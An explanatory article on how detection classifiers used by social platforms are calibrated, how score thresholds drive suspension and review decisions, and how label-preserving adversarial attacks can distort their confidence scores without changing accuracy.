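# How adversarial manipulation breaks the calibration of account-detection classifiers, and why their confidence scores can mislead moderators

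## How a detector's score decides what happens to an account

Social media platforms use detectors to find accounts that break their rules, including bots (accounts run by software), fake profiles, hijacked accounts and fraudulent advertisers. A detector is a type of classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort cases into classes. It judges whether an account or a post breaks a rule. Most detectors output a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Depending on how high the score is, the platform suspends the account, asks a human moderator to look at it or leaves it alone.

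Using a detector's score to decide on suspensions works well only if the score is a reliable probability. If an account scored at 0.95 has a 95% chance of being a bot, a platform can decide sensibly how many mistaken suspensions to tolerate. But people who run bots can avoid suspension by lowering their accounts' scores just below the suspension threshold, even if the detector still correctly labels the accounts as bots.

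### Score, label and confidence

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook scores accounts for abuse. The system collects more than 20,000 features for each account, drawing on its friends, groups, devices and other neighbours in the social network. The neighbours matter because a spammer can easily control how many friend requests his own account sends, but has much less control over how many his friends send. A neural network, trained on a huge number of easily obtained but error-prone labels, condenses the features into a short list of numbers. Seven decision trees, trained on accounts labelled by human reviewers, then turn that list into the final score.

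Other detectors compute their scores differently. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied guard models, which are language models that screen what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot replies. Guard models are not account detectors, but platforms could build an account detector the same way. A guard model computes a raw value for each word it might produce next. The study took the values for the two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescaled them so that they were positive and summed to one. The results have the form of probabilities but may not behave like them. The study excluded commercial moderation services because their scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

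The score *s* is the probability that the detector assigns to the violating class. The detector labels an account "violating" if *s* is at least 0.5 and "harmless" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the detector assigns to the label it predicts, so it equals *s* for an account labelled violating and 1 − *s* for one labelled harmless. With only two classes, confidence never falls below 0.5. An account with a score of 0.03 is labelled harmless with a confidence of 0.97. Accounts with scores of 0.40 and 0.60 get opposite labels but the same confidence, 0.60.

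A detector's label for an account depends on both the account's score and a threshold that someone chose. The usual threshold of 0.5 is a convention, and researchers have changed it. Botometer, a tool from Indiana University, gives Twitter accounts a bot score, and earlier studies used 0.5 to separate humans from bots. Its third version rescaled the scores, so *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019), a study of partisan bots, used a threshold of 0.3, which matched the sensitivity of 0.5 in the older versions. An account with a score of 0.4 is a bot at that threshold but a human at 0.5.

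### From a score to a decision

Platforms use a separate set of rules to turn a detector's score into an action. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a piece of content is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that then deletes it, demotes it or sends it to a review team. Son, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, write such rules as formulas. For content that users have reported, the platform acts automatically when the predicted probability of harm exceeds a threshold, and human moderators handle the rest. For new content, which is much more plentiful, the platform automatically approves whatever the model rates as clearly harmless, and people check the rest.

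Putting the two together gives a pipeline with an upper and a lower cut. A simple version for accounts, which the rest of the discussion will use, is

$$
\text{decision}(s)=\begin{cases}\text{suspend} & s\ge 0.95\\ \text{send to a moderator} & 0.50\le s<0.95\\ \text{leave alone} & s<0.50\end{cases}
$$

Here the action threshold is 0.95, and the platform acts without a human on any account that scores at or above it. Scores from 0.50 up to 0.95 fall in the review band.

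The figures are illustrative, but Meta reportedly used a threshold close to the upper one. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a November 2025 Reuters report on internal Meta documents. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems put the certainty of fraud at 95% or more, and charged likely scammers below that threshold higher advertising rates. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective picture and that the surcharge was meant to reduce scam advertising by making suspicious advertisers less competitive. On either account, an advertiser scored at 0.94 is treated differently from one scored at 0.96.

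Platforms set a high bar for acting on a score mostly because innocent accounts vastly outnumber guilty ones. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020) points out that on a platform with billions of users, a detector whose flags are right 99% of the time would still wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of people a day. The paper also describes a softer response to suspected fakes, in which Facebook sets the account a challenge, such as a picture puzzle or a phone confirmation, and then clears the account, disables it or sets another challenge. The challenge can get harder as the detector's confidence rises, so a score can determine how harshly a platform treats an account as well as whether it acts at all.

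The range of scores that leads to human review also varies. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, describes one set-up in which moderators see the score and use it as a guide, and another in which only content close to the threshold reaches a human. In *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of moderation queues at Facebook, whether people gave content a second check depended on its type, its view count and whether its score was below a threshold. Its designers ran simulations because the placement of these thresholds, which divide work between software and staff, affects how well reviewers' time is used.

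A platform can choose an action threshold without taking the scores at face value. It can label a sample of accounts by hand, find the score above which, say, 95% of accounts really violate the rules, and set the threshold there. That percentage is the precision of the flag, and Xu and colleagues call 0.95 a common operating point for assessing it. Precision is an average over all accounts above the threshold, so it can differ from any one account's score. If the suspended accounts have accurate scores from 0.90 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.95, precision is 0.95, but an account that scores 0.90 has a one-in-ten chance of being innocent.

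A threshold set for high precision also misses many abusive accounts. In Xu and colleagues' test, a threshold with a precision of 0.95 caught half of the abusive accounts among those that had already got past Facebook's earlier defences, compared with 98% in a random sample of all accounts. The difficult cases, where an adversary has already put in some effort, cluster in the middle of the score range.

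### Calibration and how to measure it

A detector is calibrated if its scores agree with frequencies: of the accounts with a score of 0.8, about 80% really violate. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition in terms of confidence. Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat Y$ for the predicted one and $\hat P$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration means

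$$
\mathbb{P}\left(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p\right) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}
$$

If a detector is calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 to be correct. For accounts that the detector flags, the score and the confidence are the same number, so this definition of calibration is equivalent to the one based on scores.

Nobody can check the equation directly, because a finite sample contains few or no cases at any exact value of $p$. Evaluators usually sort the predictions into bins by confidence (0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on) and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots these shares against confidence. For a calibrated detector, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate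 underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a large gap may reflect only a handful of accounts.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each gap by the size of its bin:

$$
\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|
$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of cases in bin $m$, $n$ the total number of cases, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ the share of correct predictions in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ its average confidence. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin, and an ECE of 0.18 means that they differ by 18 percentage points on average. ECE misses some calibration errors, but most papers report it.

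A classifier can be accurate but poorly calibrated even when nobody is attacking it. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier from the 1990s with a 110-layer network on the same set of pictures. The large network classified more pictures correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence matched its accuracy. Newer models are not always worse calibrated, however. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that some of the most recent image models of the time were among the best calibrated. Both studies tested only image models, but the same logic applies to account detectors, whose probabilities can be unreliable even when most of their labels are correct.

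Calibration also belongs to a detector and a population jointly. Botometer's developers ran into this. According to *Social Bots* (2023), a review of bot detection, the tool's third version replaced its raw scores with calibrated ones, readable as the probability that an account is a bot. Yet *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) explains that a calibrated score still could not answer the question that users were asking, "Is this account a bot, or not?", because the answer depends on how common bots are among the accounts in question. The developers added a second figure, which they computed with Bayes' rule:

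$$
P(\text{Bot}\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid \text{Bot})\,P(\text{Bot})}{P(S\mid \text{Bot})\,P(\text{Bot})+P(S\mid \text{Human})\,\bigl(1-P(\text{Bot})\bigr)}
$$

They used 0.15 for $P(\text{Bot})$, the background share of bots. The correction can be large. If a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of bots and humans, a score of 0.8 means that bots get this score four times as often as humans do. In a population with 15% bots, the probability that an account with the same score is a bot is (4 × 0.15)/(4 × 0.15 + 0.85), or about 41%.

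Detectors are normally trained on equal numbers of abusive and benign accounts. Xu and colleagues trained the last stage of Facebook's detector on 120,000 of each, but estimated that about 5% of accounts on the live platform would have been abusive without the detector. Engineers can correct for this difference, or avoid the problem by setting thresholds from measured precision. Both methods depend on future accounts resembling those in the sample, and an adversary can create accounts that don't.

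### Manipulating the score

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, but may be able to submit inputs and see the labels or confidence scores it returns. Gray-box attacks fall in between. The attacker might know the architecture, for example, but not the model's parameters. Somebody who runs bots on a commercial platform is normally near the black-box end. They may not see a score, only that the platform suspended one account, asked another for a phone check and left a third alone. White-box tests are still useful for estimating the worst case.

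In a classic evasion attack, an attacker changes an account or post so that the detector labels it harmless. A label-preserving attack changes the detector's confidence but not the predicted label. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, built white-box and black-box versions of such attacks and tested them on image classifiers. In their reliability diagrams for one network, the bars are close to the diagonal before the attack and far from it afterwards, though accuracy is exactly the same. Changing a live account's score is harder than altering the pixels of an image, and the example below assumes that an attacker has managed it.

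### One thousand flagged accounts

In a simplified example, a detector flags 1,000 accounts as bots and gives each a score of either 0.95 or 0.60. The 800 accounts scored 0.95 include 760 bots (95%), and the 200 scored 0.60 include 120 bots (60%). The scores match the frequencies exactly, so the ECE is 0. Overall, 880 of the 1,000 flags are correct, or 88%. Under the pipeline above, the platform suspends the 800 accounts scored 0.95 and sends the other 200 to moderators.

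Now the people behind 400 of the bots that scored 0.95 alter their accounts so that the detector gives them 0.60 instead, and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts at 0.95, suspended automatically | 800 | 400 |
| Bots among them | 760 | 360 |
| Innocent accounts among them | 40 (5%) | 40 (10%) |
| Accounts at 0.60, sent to moderators | 200 | 600 |
| Bots among them | 120 | 520 |
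| Innocent accounts among them | 80 | 80 |
| Flags that are right | 88% | 88% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 |

Every account keeps its label, because 0.60 is still above 0.5, so the share of correct flags cannot move. The calibration error does:

$$
\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{400}{1000}\,|0.90-0.95|+\frac{600}{1000}\,|0.867-0.60|=0.02+0.16=0.18
$$

Most of the error is in the lower group, where 87% of the accounts scored 0.60 are now bots, so the detector is badly underconfident. In the upper group it has become slightly overconfident, even though none of the remaining accounts were changed. That group still has its 40 innocent accounts, but so many bots have left it that the innocent share has doubled.

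That doubling is easy to misread as a rise in the number of people wrongly suspended. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) separates enforcement precision, a percentage, from the number of items removed by mistake. In the example, precision among suspended accounts drops from 95% to 90%, but the platform wrongly suspends the same 40 people before and after the manipulation. It also lets 400 more bots escape automatic suspension, which triples the review queue, where 80 innocent people now wait among 520 bots instead of 120.

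Raising scores instead of lowering them would hurt the owners of innocent accounts. If somebody raised the scores of the 80 innocent accounts in the lower group of the original 1,000 from 0.60 to 0.95, no labels would change and 88% of the flags would still be right. The ECE would be about 0.12, lower than in the previous case, but the platform would suspend 120 innocent accounts without human review, up from 40.

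Both versions work because the label and the decision use different cuts. Laboratory accuracy is the share of correct labels, and the label changes only at 0.5, while the platform's decision also changes at 0.95. An attack that "preserves the label" can leave a bot's score anywhere between 0.5 and 1, a range that contains two different outcomes for the account. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which describes the company's current trials of more advanced AI in enforcement, says that every model must meet accuracy benchmarks before deployment and that the company tracks accuracy afterwards. If accuracy here means the share of correct labels at a single cut, these checks would miss both versions of the example. Hand-checking a sample of suspended accounts would at least reveal the fall in precision.

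A change in confidence doesn't always affect what happens to the account. A drop from 0.99 to 0.96 worsens the calibration of an accurate detector but leaves the suspension in place. If a platform suspended every account scoring 0.5 or above and had no review band, a label-preserving attack would achieve nothing, but the platform would also suspend every innocent account the detector flagged. Platforms set high thresholds to spare those people, but a higher threshold also widens the range of scores at which a bot can avoid suspension while still being labelled a bot.

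## The case for giving moderators calibrated scores

A platform that suspends accounts will sometimes suspend innocent people and sometimes leave bots alone. The main argument for calibrated scores is that they let the platform weigh one mistake against the other for each account. The argument comes from decision theory and gives a formula for the threshold at which the platform should act.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

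Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the standard version. Each mistake has a cost, which need not be money and could be wasted time or the severity of an illness. Let $p$ be the probability that an account is a bot, $C_{fp}$ the cost of suspending an innocent account and $C_{fn}$ the cost of missing a bot. Correct decisions cost nothing. Suspending the account has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{fp}$, because the platform pays only if the account is innocent. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of $p\,C_{fn}$. Suspension is the cheaper choice when

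$$
(1-p)\,C_{fp}\le p\,C_{fn}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\ \ge\ p^{*}=\frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}
$$

If a wrongful suspension is 19 times as bad as a missed bot, the threshold is 19/(19 + 1), or 0.95. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99, and if the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. Only the ratio matters, so a platform just has to decide how many missed bots are as bad as one wrongful suspension. The same formula can be used to work out the ratio from a threshold. Meta reportedly required 95% certainty before banning an advertiser. If its scores were true probabilities, that would imply that it considered one wrongful ban as bad as 19 missed scammers.

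Human review adds a third option. Suppose a review costs $r$ and the moderator always gets the answer right. Review then has the lowest expected cost for any $p$ between $r/C_{fn}$ and $1-r/C_{fp}$. The review band used earlier, from 0.50 to 0.95, is best if a review costs half as much as a missed bot and a wrongful suspension costs ten times as much as a missed bot. With a ratio of 19 and the same review cost, the option to check doubtful accounts instead of guessing raises the upper cutoff to about 0.97.

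The rule depends on $p$ being a true probability. Suppose an overconfident detector scores 100 accounts at 0.95, but only 80 of them are bots. Suspending them all does as much harm as missing 380 bots (20 wrongful suspensions × 19), while leaving them all alone misses 80. Under the rule, the platform would suspend them, which does nearly five times as much harm as doing nothing. OpenAI warned in the documentation for its moderation service, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, that the service's scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities".

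### Can a platform manage without probabilities?

One objection to calibrated scores is that a platform could instead try many thresholds on labelled accounts and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe this method and note that it doesn't need accurate probabilities, only an accurate ranking. For account detection, that means bots tend to score higher than humans.

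Searching for a single threshold works well for a platform with one cost ratio and a stable population, but that ratio often differs between accounts. Suspending a shop that takes all its orders through its page does more harm than suspending a week-old account with no followers, so a platform may want a threshold of 0.99 for the shop and 0.80 for the new account. With calibrated scores, it can calculate both thresholds from the formula. Without them, it has to search for a separate threshold for each cost ratio, and doing this for all possible ratios would amount to calibrating the detector.

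Thresholds on raw scores also go out of date. Instagram Engineering's *Five things I learned about working on content quality at Instagram* describes how the scores used to filter recommended posts could jump from one day to the next because of a fault in the data feeding a model. It advises against raw thresholds and recommends either recalibrating every day against freshly labelled examples or filtering by percentile, such as removing the top 1% of scores. Instagram had moved to percentiles and planned to add calibration later. Percentiles protect against a shift that moves all scores together, but a percentile filter removes the same share of content even if the number of violating posts doubles overnight.

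### What calibration changed for Botometer's users

Botometer's raw score was easy to mistake for a probability. Its classifier was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, and the score was the fraction of trees that classified an account as a bot. According to *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, many users took a score of 0.3 to mean that 30% of similar accounts were bots, or that the account was 30% automated. Both readings were wrong, and an explanation on the website didn't end the confusion.

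The raw scores also clustered near the middle of the range, and a fairly small difference in score could separate accounts that were probably human from accounts that were probably bots. A user who looked up a single account had no way of knowing this, so a middling score looked like a sign that the classification was uncertain.

The developers fixed this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples. In its basic form, the calibrated score $q$ is

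$$
q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a s+b)}}
$$

where $s$ is the raw score and the numbers $a$ and $b$ are chosen to make $q$ match the labels as well as possible. The curve stretched the crowded middle so that the calibrated scores spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Because it always rises, an account that scored higher than another before calibration still does so afterwards. Calibration therefore left the AUC unchanged. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, and it depends only on ranking.

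Calibration made Botometer's scores easier to act on, though it didn't make the tool better at telling bots from humans. Some Twitter accounts automatically used Botometer to call out other accounts as bots, and their owners had been picking somewhat arbitrary thresholds. Once Botometer also supplied a probability adjusted for how rare bots are, the owners could choose a threshold based on how much they minded false accusations.

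In the developers' survey of 731 visitors to the site, occasional users worried more about humans misclassified as bots, perhaps because many of them were checking their own accounts. Frequent users worried more about missed bots. A single yes-or-no label can't suit both groups, but a probability lets each decide how to weigh the two kinds of error. The respondents were volunteers from the public, though, not platform moderators.

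### Spending reviewers' time where the detector is likely to be wrong

Moderators can check only a small share of what a platform hosts, so a second argument for good probabilities is that they help choose which cases people see. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on toxic comments. They assumed that moderators could review a fraction α of all comments and would always label them correctly, with the model's label standing for the rest. They called the share of reviewed comments that the model had got wrong the *review efficiency*, or RE. A review changes the outcome only if the model was wrong, so the accuracy of people and model together is

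$$
\text{combined accuracy}(\alpha)=\text{model accuracy}+\alpha\times \mathrm{RE}(\alpha)
$$

The study compared two ways of choosing which comments to send for review. The common method sends those with the highest toxicity scores. The alternative sends those with the highest uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. When reviewers have little time, the first method gives them mostly comments with scores near 1, which the model has usually labeled correctly. If the scores are calibrated, the second method maximizes efficiency, because the chance that a label is wrong is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$.

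Kivlichan and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model, on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. Routing comments by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. The whole system improved much less. Its AUC rose by about 0.01, and a related measure that gives more weight to the rare toxic comments rose by about 0.05. The overall improvement was smaller because the efficiency gain applies only to the comments that moderators review. If they review 5% of comments, a gain of 30 points in efficiency adds only 1.5 points to combined accuracy. Even so, on the Wikipedia comments, changing the review queue improved the AUC more than any change of model did.

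The efficiency advantage disappeared when moderators could review more comments. On Wikipedia, routing by toxicity gave higher combined accuracy once they could review more than about 10% of comments. The models made more false alarms than misses, so working down the list of flagged comments eventually caught more errors. On the news sites, where only about 2.5% of comments were toxic, this happened at a lower review percentage.

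The study also counts both kinds of error equally, which is a serious limitation for suspensions. If a wrongful suspension is 19 times as bad as a missed bot, the expected saving from a review is the smaller of $p$ and $19(1-p)$, in units of one missed bot. That saving is 0.50 for an account scored 0.50, 0.95 for one scored 0.95 and 0.19 for one scored 0.99. Reviewers should therefore start with accounts near the action threshold of 0.95 rather than near 0.5. Below 0.95, this order is the same as the common method of ordering by score, so that method suits suspensions better than the results on comments suggest, except at the very top of the range. Calibration matters just as much here, because the platform has to know which accounts really are near 0.95.

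The study also does not show that a lower calibration error produces a better queue. One change to the training method raised the basic model's ECE on Wikipedia from about 0.02 to 0.15, but models trained that way tended to do better when paired with reviewers because they ranked comments better. Kivlichan and colleagues concluded that standard calibration measures are a poor guide to how well a model works with moderators, since a queue depends on the order of the cases. The study's reviewers were simulated and never made mistakes.

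### Combining many models in one queue

A large platform has many detectors, and their scores may not be comparable. A score of 0.7 from a nudity model and 0.7 from a hate-speech model can mean very different risks, yet the posts compete for the same reviewers. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta dealt with this. At the end of 2021, about 15,000 people reviewed more than 2 million pieces of content a day for the company.

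Meta's system rescales the score from each risk model and keeps the highest result:

$$
\hat y=\max_i f_i(x_i)
$$

Here $x_i$ is the score from model $i$, and $f_i$ multiplies it by a number that depends on the range the score falls in. The system learns these multipliers from reviewers' decisions. If reviewers keep finding that high scores from one model belong to harmless posts, its multipliers fall and the posts it scores highly move down the queue. The ranking also uses predicted views, so a fast-spreading post comes before an equally harmful one that few people will see.

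The method is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its own choices. Meta needs this kind of algorithm because it finds out whether a post broke the rules only if somebody reviews it. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus to scores it has little evidence about, which sends some uncertain posts to reviewers partly to learn from them. It updates the multipliers every five minutes and gives older decisions less weight, because users learn to evade detection and Meta changes its rules.

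Meta tested the system for 12 days in August 2021 against its previous one, which ranked everything with a single general model. With the same number of reviewers, the new system removed 13% more harm, measured by severity and expected views. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could have been small. Avadhanula and colleagues estimated that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match it.

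This is the best evidence that calibration is worth money to a real platform, but it does not test calibrated probabilities. The rescaled scores estimate severity, with harmless posts counted as zero, and the bonus is designed to raise them. The comparison also changed several things at once, including the number of models, so we can't credit the whole 13% to calibration. And the system ranked posts for review rather than accounts for suspension.

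Meta has since worked on improving the probabilities themselves. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for multicalibration, which means calibration within subgroups as well as overall. A bot detector could be calibrated on average while its scores ran too high for accounts in one language and too low for those in another, and users of the first language would then suffer more wrongful suspensions. MCGrad trains decision trees to find groups of cases where the scores are off, corrects those scores, and repeats the process until further corrections stop helping. Engineers only have to specify the relevant features, such as country or age, rather than every group.

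Meta uses the method in hundreds of models. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models, and in a separate comparison of more than 120 models, it reduced ECE for 86%. The method can correct two accounts with the same score differently, so it often improved ranking as well, which Platt scaling can't do. Tax and colleagues list content moderation among the uses of calibration, but these figures are totals across Meta's models, not results for account detectors.

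### Calibration in recent bot detectors

Researchers have also started to build calibration into bot detectors from the start, in response to bots that copy a real person's profile or writing. Such a bot's text looks human while its connections still look suspicious, so the detector has to weigh the two against each other.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Certainly Bot Or Not?*, built a detector that examines an account's profile data, posts and social connections separately. For each source it produces a range of possible values instead of a single estimate, and the range is wider when the evidence is weaker. A separate network estimates how far to trust each source for that account. If that estimate is uncertain, as it may be with an unfamiliar kind of account, the detector relies more on what it learned about accounts in general.

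The study evaluated the probabilities by negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily and is better when lower. On Cresci-15, an older set of Twitter accounts, negative log-likelihood fell to 0.08, from 0.39 for a plain detector with the same inputs, while accuracy rose from 92% to 97%. The gains were much smaller on two newer datasets, for example from 0.34 to 0.31 on TwiBot-20. General-purpose methods for estimating uncertainty didn't reliably help, and one more than doubled the negative log-likelihood on TwiBot-20 with almost no change in accuracy.

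Wu and colleagues imitated camouflage by adding random links between bots and humans. The new detector lost only about 2 points of accuracy, even when they added the most links. In a harder test, they trained it on TwiBot-20 and applied it to the other two datasets. Its AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.50 on Cresci-15, no better than guessing, and to 0.65 on the third dataset. But it was much less certain about bots from those datasets, whereas the plain detector remained confident about many bots from the third one. This uncertainty is useful to a platform, which can send the accounts the detector can't classify to a moderator.

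Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, took a simpler approach. They trained four separate models, called experts, on an account's connections, profile, text and behaviour, applied Platt scaling to each, and took a weighted average of the calibrated scores. A fifth expert checks for disagreement among the others, such as human-looking text on an account with suspicious connections. The table gives results on TwiBot-22, a large and difficult set of Twitter accounts. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the score and the truth, and F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bots caught.

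| Combination of experts | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Chosen threshold | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.264 | 0.255 | 0.781 | 0.70 | 0.591 |
| Calibrated scores | 0.091 | 0.170 | 0.781 | 0.20 | 0.595 |
| Calibrated scores and fifth expert | 0.086 | 0.169 | 0.781 | 0.21 | 0.596 |

Calibration cut the ECE by about two-thirds and barely changed the ranking or the F1, but it moved the threshold that gave the best F1 from 0.70 to about 0.20. In a closely related test, fixing the threshold at 0.5 lowered the F1 from 0.594 to 0.436 on the same scores. A platform that calibrates its detector must therefore also reset its thresholds, or it will unintentionally change how it treats accounts.

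Qian and colleagues also replaced the text of selected bots with matched text from humans. The text expert's F1 dropped from 0.92 to 0.68, while the combined detector remained stable. That is encouraging, but they evaluated the detector's labels rather than its calibration, and they did not test bots that also disguise their profiles or connections.

### The assumption behind all of these methods

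Every method here learns how scores relate to frequencies from past cases and then applies what it has learned to new ones. Elkan made the assumption precise in a theorem about corrections for how common bots are, such as Botometer's. A correction of this kind is valid only if the mix of bots and humans is all that has changed. Within each group, accounts must look the way they did before:

$$
P'(x\mid \text{bot})=P(x\mid \text{bot}),\qquad P'(x\mid \text{human})=P(x\mid \text{human})
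$$

where $x$ stands for an account's features and the prime marks the new population. People who redesign their bots to get lower scores break the first equation. A curve fitted to last month's bots then gives the wrong probabilities for this month's, however well it fitted at the time.

Frequent updates shorten the delay but can't remove it. Meta's system changes its multipliers every five minutes, but it can't detect that a model has become unreliable until reviewers have judged posts the model scored. The bonus for uncertain scores helps only with content that some risk model has already flagged. If a post scores too low to be reviewed, it adds no data that could correct its score.

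## The case that confidence can be attacked while accuracy holds

Bots that change for ordinary reasons can spoil a detector's calibration. Some researchers have studied how much damage an attacker can do by deliberately manipulating a classifier's confidence while leaving its predicted labels unchanged. Their experiments show that confidence is easy to manipulate, often easier than the label. Nearly all the experiments used image classifiers in a laboratory, and none of those described here attacked an account detector.

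### Making right answers look doubtful and wrong ones certain

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack called ACE, for "attack on confidence estimation". It uses the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs. A decision boundary separates the pictures the classifier labels as cats from those it labels as dogs, and its confidence in a label grows with the picture's distance from that boundary. ACE alters each picture slightly, moving correctly classified pictures towards the boundary and misclassified ones away from it, but never across it. Every picture keeps its label, so accuracy stays the same. But a user who asks only for the model's most confident answers now gets many of its mistakes.

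In one demonstration, a classifier mislabelled a pair of binoculars as a tank, with low confidence. After the attack, it gave the "tank" label a higher confidence score for the binoculars than for a real tank.

Galil and El-Yaniv illustrate a motive for such an attack with a lender that grants loans to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker trying to bankrupt the lender could make the model mislabel people who will default, but this would lower its accuracy, which the lender probably monitors. ACE would instead raise the model's confidence in the defaulters it already wrongly expects to repay, so that they rank above other applicants while accuracy stays the same.

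ACE also needs smaller alterations than ordinary evasion, because it doesn't have to push anything across the decision boundary. An evasion attempt fails if it stops short of that boundary, but ACE does some harm as soon as one wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than one right answer.

### Selective risk and the risk-coverage curve

To measure this harm, Galil and El-Yaniv imagined a user who accepts only predictions with a confidence of at least some threshold $\theta$ and deals with the rest in another way, such as asking an expert. *Coverage* is the share of predictions that the user accepts. *Selective risk* is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong:

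$$
\text{selective risk}(\theta)=\frac{\text{number of wrong predictions with confidence}\ge\theta}{\text{number of predictions with confidence}\ge\theta}
$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged accounts, automatic suspension has a coverage of 0.80 and a selective risk of 5%. After 400 bots lower their scores, coverage falls to 0.40 and selective risk rises to 10%.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. If confidence is informative, the curve starts low and climbs to the overall error rate at full coverage. One of Galil and El-Yaniv's classifiers was wrong about 5% of the time overall but only 0.5% of the time on the 80% of pictures it was most confident about. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. Confidence scores affect the AURC only through how they rank the predictions.

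Two reference points make AURC easier to read. Let $e$ be the overall error rate. If confidence has nothing to do with correctness, selective risk is about $e$ at every coverage, so AURC is also about $e$. In the worst case, every wrong prediction ranks above every right one. Selective risk is then 1 until coverage $c$ reaches $e$, after which it falls as $e/c$:

$$
\mathrm{AURC}_{\max}=e+\int_e^1\frac{e}{c}\,dc=e\,(1-\ln e)
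$$

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five classifiers on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Their white-box attacker could change each pixel's intensity by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than one of the 256 steps in an ordinary image file. Their black-box attacker, which saw only the model's labels, prepared the alterations on ten other networks and could change each pixel by up to 0.05. The table compares the results with the two reference points.

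| Classifier | Accuracy, before and after | AURC before | AURC, black-box attack | AURC, white-box attack | AURC if confidence were uninformative | Worst possible AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 0.070 | 0.457 | 0.555 | 0.240 | 0.582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 0.069 | 0.301 | 0.553 | 0.223 | 0.558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 0.090 | 0.318 | 0.625 | 0.282 | 0.638 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.067 | 0.360 | 0.522 | 0.229 | 0.566 |
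| VGG16 | 73.5% | 0.081 | 0.298 | 0.572 | 0.265 | 0.617 |

The white-box attack came within 8% of the worst possible value on every model. On EfficientNetB0, almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The black-box attack was weaker, but it still made every model's confidence ranking worse than random.

The black-box attack was most effective against ResNet50, probably because the ten networks used to prepare the attack were also ResNet50s. With pixel changes of at most 0.005, ResNet50's AURC rose to 0.44, compared with 0.19 to 0.24 for the other four models. The attack is therefore much more effective when the attacker has a close copy of the target.

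More elaborate ways of estimating confidence also failed. Averaging five networks helped somewhat, but the black-box attack still raised AURC from 0.064 to 0.29, or to 0.38 when the attacker's networks had the same design. SelectiveNet learns during training which cases to decline. In one test, a white-box attack raised its error rate on the pictures it accepted from 0.7% to 8.3%.

### Four attacks on the probabilities

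AURC doesn't capture every kind of damage. If an attacker lowered all of a detector's confidences from 0.9–1.0 to 0.5–0.6 but kept their order, AURC would stay the same, even though the confidences would be useless as probabilities. Obadinma and colleagues designed their label-preserving attacks to damage the probabilities themselves.

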